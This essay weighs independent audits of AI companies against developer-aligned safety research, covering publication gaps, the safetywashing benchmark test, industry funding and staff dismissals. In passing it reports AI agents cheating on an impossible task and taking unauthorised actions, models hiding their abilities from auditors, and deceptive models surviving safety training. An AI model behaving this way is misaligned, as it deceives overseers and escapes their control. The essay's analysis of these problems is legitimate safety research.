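In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at research on what happens after AI systems are released. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They then searched all the papers for high-risk topics, dividing credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. These topics made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

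Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but the universities did only slightly better. The differences between topics are more revealing than the totals. The percentages below are the study's counts divided by each group's total output, 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities.

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
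|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but on misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. This pattern is consistent with commercial incentives, because paying customers complain about invented facts, while the victims of misinformation are often other people. The two groups hardly differed on flattery and persuasion. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. Safety and reliability as a whole made up about 17% of companies' output and about 12% of universities'.

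The search covered only titles and abstracts, using a short list of words that included "addictive" but not "addiction" or "companion". Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, which discuss some of these risks. The search found only six company papers on behaviour, so a few missed ones would change the findings.

*Brainrot* (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at AI conferences in 2025 concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills, while more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Psychologists and doctors who study these harms would usually publish elsewhere. A shortage of academic research doesn't clear the companies of responsibility, because they hold the chat logs that academics would need, though the shortage could also have other causes.

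The field's priorities have also moved towards the needs of companies that run chatbots. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The shift alone doesn't show that companies caused it, because anyone worried about products that more than a billion people use would want this work too.

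### The safetywashing test

A company can also influence what counts as progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety. They devised a test for benchmarks that make this easy:

1. Collect many models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests and 26 chat models.
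2. Rescale each test to the same average and spread, and find the weighted combination that best separates the models (the first principal component). Each model's total is its capability score. In their data, this one number captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by the safety benchmark, then calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

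ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means they have the reverse order, and values near 0 mean they have little relation. The following example uses five invented models.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness test (rank) | Resistance to jailbreaks (rank) |
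|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 (1) | 78% (1) | 60% (3) |
| B | 2.5 (2) | 66% (3) | 35% (5) |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 70% (2) | 82% (1) |
| D | −2.0 (4) | 51% (4) | 71% (2) |
| E | −5.0 (5) | 40% (5) | 48% (4) |

On the truthfulness test, only B and C change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. On jailbreaks, Σ*d*² is 4 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 22, and ρ is 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. The developer of model D could probably raise its truthfulness score just by training a larger model, but would need to change something else to improve its resistance to jailbreaks.

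Ren and colleagues' real results varied just as widely.

| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench: giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval: treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
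| Avoiding flattery | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.8 is barely distinguishable from another ability test. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The scoring formula can matter as much as the topic. Two common ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and 0.20. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety result. That part correlates with capability at 0.77, and the test's designers had included it only for comparison.

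Greater capability may bring real improvements in some safety properties. A model that knows more medicine, for example, gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which makes patients safer. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models grow. They conclude that safety researchers should therefore work on other problems, and that a company shouldn't claim credit for special safety work when its scores on these properties rise. They add that better scores don't necessarily mean less risk overall, because more capable models also have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

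A high correlation could also arise because the richest companies build the most capable models and do the most safety training. That doesn't fully explain the TruthfulQA result, because the correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which companies have not yet trained to behave as chatbots. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test that gave random scores would also have a low correlation.

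The test also needs far more models than the five above. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on AI agents, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. It also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" got a main score of 0.69 on one benchmark, higher than five of the 21 real models. A developer choosing a model by that score could pick one that can't tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

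### Industry money in universities

Outside researchers can depend on AI companies too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) checked the published CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received some. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had. Counting graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, raised that number to 32.

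The CVs of another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics didn't make clear whether they had received direct company funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Among professors whose funding was known, the share was 58% both for the ethicists and for all AI professors, so there is no sign that companies singled out the ethicists. A professor who received a single award years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory runs on company money. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will drift towards questions their funders like, but they don't claim that companies meant to influence anyone.

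The companies' share is much smaller when measured by number of papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry figure is a lower limit because it counts only funding that authors chose to acknowledge.

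Neither study shows that money changed what anyone researched. The closest evidence comes from a neighbouring field, where *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of prominent papers. The ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would appear if companies preferred to fund studies of their users' behaviour over studies of their own products, but also if researchers who distrust the platforms refused their money.

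### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company has more direct control over its own staff. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three sent an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

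OpenAI responded the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying an investigation had found that the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

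Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

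Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI doesn't object to all contact with METR. It had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack and would bring it in again in November, but both times OpenAI had agreed the terms in advance.

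The three also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That could be true even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong have reason to say less. The evaluators now working at OpenAI depend partly on what its staff will tell them.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

Developers do publish unfavourable findings about their own models, and Strauss and colleagues list several. Anthropic's researchers reported that training on human preferences, the method that made chatbots popular, can reward a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. They also found that more of this training could make some behaviour worse, for example by strengthening the political views a model expresses. Google DeepMind's researchers tested their company's models for dangerous abilities and rated persuasion as a greater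 concern than hacking. In 2024 Anthropic showed that models trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

Companies have also paid for criticism by outsiders. Google sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored it in two of those years. Abdalla and Abdalla rightly treat this sponsorship as a conflict of interest, but it didn't stop the first conference from publishing *Gender Shades*, which found flaws in Microsoft's facial analysis software.

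So companies don't hide everything that makes them look bad. But most of these findings concern weaknesses that rival models probably share, and none of them is an estimate of how many customers a product has harmed. Anthropic's disclosure of the long-unnoticed gap in one of its misuse filters is a better counterexample, because the failure was the company's own.

Companies can also stop publishing. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues think the company may be holding work back from competitors. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a broader decline in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 over the past two releases, though changes to the index's criteria may explain some of the drop.

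## Should researchers put independent scrutiny first?

AI companies fund plenty of research on training methods and filters, but much less on the harm their own products do. Safety researchers could respond by putting independent scrutiny first, so that the next available researcher or dollar would normally go to testing developers' claims before developer-aligned research. This view is about where to add effort, so someone can hold it and still think training research matters more overall.

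The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Developers will not supply enough scrutiny themselves.
2. Outsiders can do it well enough.
3. Their findings change decisions.
4. Much developer-aligned research would happen anyway.

The conclusion holds only if all four are at least partly true. If findings changed nothing, for example, it wouldn't matter how good the outsiders were.

### Who has taken which side

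Most of the public argument in autumn 2026 was about the related question of whether people who care about safety should work at AI companies. It intensified on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Antonin (2026) reports that Coxon called Anthropic's safety work sincere but said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

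A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) argued that these companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. Fortune reported that he has also said independent third parties should look more closely at the companies' safety methods. But he mainly wants people to help build AI that is safe by design, as his non-profit LawZero does, so it isn't clear that he would put audits first.

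Joe Benton (2026) comes closer to that position. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* he argues that politicians won't find the will to restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what is happening inside them. Miles Brundage similarly left OpenAI and later founded AVERI. He told Fortune that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. But Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to internal safety work and regulation.

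Stephen Casper, who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, has the most radical view. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said he would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems (those much smarter than people) follow their creators' goals. He thinks most of the danger comes from companies and institutions, and he wants standards, transparency and checks on power. He still spends about half his time on technical work, studying how to make safeguards survive tampering and how to remove dangerous abilities from models.

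On the other side, the blogger Scott Alexander defends safety staff who stay. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause in AI development but wants a backup plan in case it fails. Under that plan, the more careful companies would use whatever lead they had over their rivals to work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They would need good alignment teams, and those teams would shrink if everyone worried about AI resigned. ("SURA" is his name for the view he rejects, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".)

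Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the backup plan is functionally the same as racing, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to build dangerous AI before anyone else does (Vitalik, 2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but says that this doesn't settle what one person should do at the margin. Likewise, the world needs both auditors and people who improve training, but a researcher still has to pick one.

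### Whether developers check themselves enough

The basic argument for the first premise is economic. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, describes safety from extinction as a common good, which gives developers too little incentive to invest in it. Suppose a $100 million safety programme would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which the company would bear only 5%. The company would spend $100 million to save $50 million, so it has no financial reason to run the programme, even though society would gain $900 million overall.

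Brundage and colleagues add that employees in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves, and that managers can press safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early so that it ships on time. Both can happen even when everyone is sincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

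A sceptic could answer that companies have good commercial reasons to be audited, and Brundage and colleagues list several. An audit can find a fault before it causes an expensive incident, reassure business customers and provide evidence in court. If these benefits were large, companies would presumably be buying rigorous audits already. Brundage and colleagues answer that customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one that spends less and makes the same claims. The careful company gets little reward for its extra spending until enough customers, insurers or governments insist on proof.

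That answer is convincing, but its premise holds better for some questions than for others. After an embarrassing incident, companies sometimes investigate more thoroughly than any outsider could, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts. They have much less reason to investigate a question whose answer might delay a release.

### Whether outsiders are good enough

Outsiders are much better at proving that a system has failed than that it's safe. A campaign group with a few accounts can disprove a claim that parents will receive alerts. But UK AISI's auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities, even with access to the models' internals. The second premise is therefore true for testing specific claims, but so far mostly false for certifying that an advanced model has no dangerous hidden tendencies.

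A shortage of people makes this worse. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that METR is struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, to answer all the developers' safety claims and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. According to Fortune, the few people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Brundage suggests combining people from accountancy, computer security, AI safety and universities, since few individuals know enough about all of these areas.

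A shortage of auditors is a reason to become one. If METR has to turn down useful work because it lacks staff, another competent person there would probably achieve a lot. But more staff would not solve the problem of access, because evaluators can't examine a model that the company won't show them.

Overstretched outsiders should be compared with the companies' actual safety and security teams, which Barnes says feel badly under-resourced too. An auditor who works with several companies can also compare them and pass on what works, which no insider can do.

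### Whether findings change decisions

The third premise is the weakest of the four. In the Belfer Center study, only 14% of significant findings drew a specific and proportionate public response from the company. A researcher who expects a good report to lead to a public fix will usually be disappointed.

Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. They also expect companies that know an outsider will check their safeguards to add stronger ones early. This effect wouldn't show up in any count of responses. It seems likely, but nobody has measured it in AI. The closest evidence is still from Gujarat, where factories polluted less once auditors began reporting honestly.

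Incidents seem to have changed companies' behaviour more than audits have. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. They did so partly because of a letter from more than a thousand employees calling for tools to slow AI development. Both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

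Outside researchers seem most useful when they explain an incident that is already public, as investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. They can also improve their chances of being useful by naming the product, making the result easy to check and retesting the product later, as the auditors of face classifiers did.

### Who would do the training research otherwise

In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) gives an argument for the fourth premise while defending people who take alignment jobs at AI companies. Halberstadt argues that a worried researcher who turns down a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind won't slow the company down, because plenty of talented engineers want to work there, and someone equally good who cares less about catastrophe will take the job.

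A commenter turned this argument around. If someone equally good would otherwise fill an alignment job at a leading company, then people who worry about catastrophe are free to go elsewhere, and organisations such as METR can probably be staffed only by people who do worry. But the commenter didn't accept that premise, suspecting that these jobs sometimes stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates.

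Halberstadt replied that the replacement would be just as talented but would concentrate on whatever gets the current model released, even if that work taught nobody anything about more advanced models. This is a good point, and it limits the fourth premise. Companies would certainly go on training their models with human feedback, no matter who turned down the job. They are less likely to replace somebody who studies an inherently safer design that won't be useful for years. An outsider choosing between an audit and such long-term research can't assume that the research will happen anyway.

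### Finding a flaw does not fix it

The most obvious reason to prefer training research is that a report alone can't make a chatbot safer. Testers have shown repeatedly that a teenager can get harmful advice by saying the request is for fiction. Another report of this problem would probably achieve less than a training method that fixed it and still let chatbots help novelists write about suicide.

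Casper answers that companies often fail to use methods they already have. His examples are a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree, Grok's praise of Hitler, and Grok's undressing of people in photographs. He says researchers understood the first two problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them, and that preventing the third needed no new research because the company could have refused such requests. He expects carelessness or malice to cause 10 or 100 catastrophes for every one that surprises a well-meaning developer using the best available methods.

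Three examples can't establish the ratio, and he chose them because they supported it. He also gave the interview before the Hugging Face attack, which supports it less clearly. OpenAI did miss early signs, but its agents also quickly replaced a message board that staff had wiped. Better supervision might have stopped them. A training method that made agents report an impossible task instead of cheating might have too, but nobody has yet shown that a reliable one exists.

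Another reply, which doesn't depend on whose fault the incidents were, is that training methods also need independent evidence that they work. Safety training generally failed to remove the deception from models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to deceive, and a developer who had applied it and assumed success would have been wrong. A method's inventors have some of the same incentives as a company selling a product. They want their idea to succeed, and they usually choose the test, which may mostly measure general ability. Scrutiny is therefore part of finding a fix, and somebody who tests a popular training method may help more people than somebody who proposes a new one.

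Casper also thinks that better alignment could increase the total risk. He borrows the idea from the *Jevons paradox*, the observation that more efficient steam engines can lead people to burn more coal, because running an engine becomes cheaper. For AI, the calculation is

total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

If a new method halves the harm per use, total harm rises by half if companies respond by tripling the number of uses, but falls if use grows by only a quarter. The result depends on how much of the extra use would not have happened without the safety improvement, and Casper offers no measurement of this.

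The same calculation applies to audits, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to argue for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing partly because it would make customers and investors confident enough to adopt more AI. An audit that finds no problems can therefore increase use, just as a better training method can, without making the product safer. If the Jevons argument is right, it supports critical findings and strict standards rather than auditing in general.

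### Access, computing power and later systems

Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have vastly more information and resources than the public. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far less computing power than OpenAI had for its own inquiry. Alexander's backup plan depends on research that only insiders could do, because that work would involve the most advanced models just before they became superintelligent.

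This is a strong reason to do training research inside a company, but a weaker reason to do scrutiny there, because the public benefits from an insider's discovery only if the company acts on it or lets somebody publish it. An outsider who can prove one thing in public may do more good than an insider who has to keep several discoveries secret. Halberstadt thinks insiders also have more influence over decisions, and that a resignation attracts more attention than turning down a job, as Coxon's did. But this works only for people who are prepared to resign, so Halberstadt advises them to state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave.

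Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks could monitor the parts that change quickly, while auditors could less frequently review what changes slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A test that others can rerun also stays useful after its first result is out of date, but only if its authors have the money and patience to keep using it.

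A harder objection is that audits of today's chatbots may reveal little about far more capable systems. If a future model can recognise every test and plan around it, a record of good behaviour from 2026 will be weak evidence that it is safe. The objection also applies to a lot of developer-aligned research. Halberstadt describes a debate in which critics of work on current models say its techniques are unlikely to carry over to superintelligence, while defenders say researchers learn useful lessons from it and might make one or two more generations of models safe enough to help with the research.

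Besides producing technical results, audits could shape how AI is governed later. Brundage and colleagues argue that early customs about access and disclosure can shape what the law can later demand. Casper also wants to set precedents and build institutions now, because he thinks society will have to manage AI risk indefinitely. These effects help only if governments have time to use what auditors learn, so someone who expects superintelligence within two years has a good reason to discount them.

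### False assurance, free help and lost access

A weak audit can be worse than none if people believe it too readily. Suppose one in five systems has a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor finds such flaws a third of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the system has a serious flaw is

(0.2 × ⅔) / (0.2 × ⅔ + 0.8) ≈ 14%

So the audit should lower a customer's estimate only from 20% to 14%. A customer who takes the clean result as proof of safety and stops watching for problems is worse off than one who never heard of the audit. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are meant to prevent this mistake, but a company's advertising will probably mention the audit and leave out the level. Researchers who have only weak methods would do better to look for failures than to issue certificates.

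Some researchers may also dislike giving a rich company free quality control, since the company can fix the bad answers they find and announce an improvement. If the fix protects users, it is worth making even though the company benefits. But that benefit is a reason to choose questions carefully, because an unpaid critic adds little by answering a question the company would readily have paid a contractor to answer. Critics add more by investigating what the company would rather not know, such as whether its monitoring catches criminals, and by publishing the answer so that customers and regulators can use it too.

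A hostile report could also end a researcher's access. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry at OpenAI. Losing access can hurt the public too, because the next investigation may never happen. Yet an evaluator that keeps its access by never publishing anything unwelcome does little for the public. Researchers can test consumer products and open-weight models without an invitation, so at least some critics can be blunt. Laws that gave evaluators a right of access would help the others.

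### An invented comparison

A simple formula shows why people who agree about most of this can still choose different projects:

value = importance × chance of success × chance that someone uses the result × chance that nobody else would have done it

Suppose a researcher has one year for a project. They could audit whether a company's chatbot really alerts parents when a child is in danger, or develop a training method that makes chatbots respond better to children in danger. All the numbers below are made up, and importance is on a scale from 0 to 100.

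| | Audit | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 60 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that someone uses the result | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it | 80% | 30% |
| Value | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The audit ranks higher, although the training method is more important and three times as likely to be used if it succeeds. The next comparison changes only the chance that someone uses the audit.

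| Chance that someone uses the audit | Value of the audit | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2 | Audit |
| 20% | 4.8 | Audit |
| 15% | 3.6 | Equal |
| 10% | 2.4 | Training method |

The ranking reverses at 15%, and the Belfer Center's two results fall on either side of that point. The training method is slightly better if the researcher uses the share of findings that drew a clear public response from the company (14%), while the audit is better if they use the share that had some effect on policy (19%). Neither figure measures exactly what the formula needs, since companies may fix things quietly and the study's findings were not all like this one. But the example shows that a fairly small disagreement about the third premise can change which option ranks higher.

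The fourth premise can also change the result of the comparison. With the original figures for the audit, the training method would match the audit if the chance that nobody else would have developed the method were 40% instead of 30%.

The formula treats the four numbers as independent, which they usually aren't. A company is most likely to use a method it already wanted, which is also the one it would most likely have developed anyway. Similarly, the audit that nobody else would do may be the one whose results the company most wants to ignore. A researcher who rates a favourite project highly on both likely use and neglect should check whether both ratings can be right.

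### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts that somebody could find out. Companies could say how long alignment jobs stay unfilled and how good the second-best applicants are, which would help settle the argument between Halberstadt and the commenter. They could also publish which outside findings led to unannounced fixes. Researchers could check whether a company expands the use of its models after announcing a safety improvement. Whether lessons from current models will apply to superintelligence is also a factual question, but nobody can test it today.

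Estimates of the overall danger explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Casper, who would stop much of that research, puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10% and says that preventing it should be the top priority. They differ mainly about what causes the danger and whether alignment work reduces it.

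Other disagreements are about values, so better data would not resolve them. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how to weigh a teenager harmed this year against a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. They could also disagree about whether the public has a right to know what risks a company is imposing on it. Benton finds it unacceptable that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. For someone who strongly shares that view, an audit has value even if nobody acts on it, so the formula's third term matters less.

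The argument about replacement also depends on values. Some people think it's wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if another person would take the job. Halberstadt's main argument can't persuade them, because it concerns only consequences. He notes that the same reasoning would seem to justify working directly on more powerful AI, which he thinks is a mistake, and admits that he has no clear-cut account of the difference.

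In a related debate, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were satisfied. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their views. Two people are a very small sample, but their exchange suggests that at least some of the public disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

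### Dividing the work

The best reason for putting scrutiny first applies to donors and governments more than to individual researchers. A company can pay for training research without making the result less useful, but its money makes an audit of that company less credible. Independent money is therefore more valuable when spent on scrutiny, and donors who spend it on research that companies would gladly fund waste this advantage. Donors still have a good reason to fund methods that companies neglect, such as LawZero's.

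Researchers should also consider what they are unusually good at. Someone with a promising idea for a safer kind of model shouldn't drop it to write mediocre audits. Someone inside a company who has access to unreleased models and enough independence to object may do more good by staying. An outsider who could do either kind of work about equally well should usually choose scrutiny, provided they pick a question the company is unlikely to answer honestly itself and know who might act on the result.

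Auditors and training researchers can help each other without merging. If an auditor finds that a chatbot fails when a request is disguised as fiction, the auditor can give the researchers some examples to work on and keep others for testing their solution. The researchers shouldn't see the test examples beforehand, and the company shouldn't be able to stop the auditor from publishing the score.
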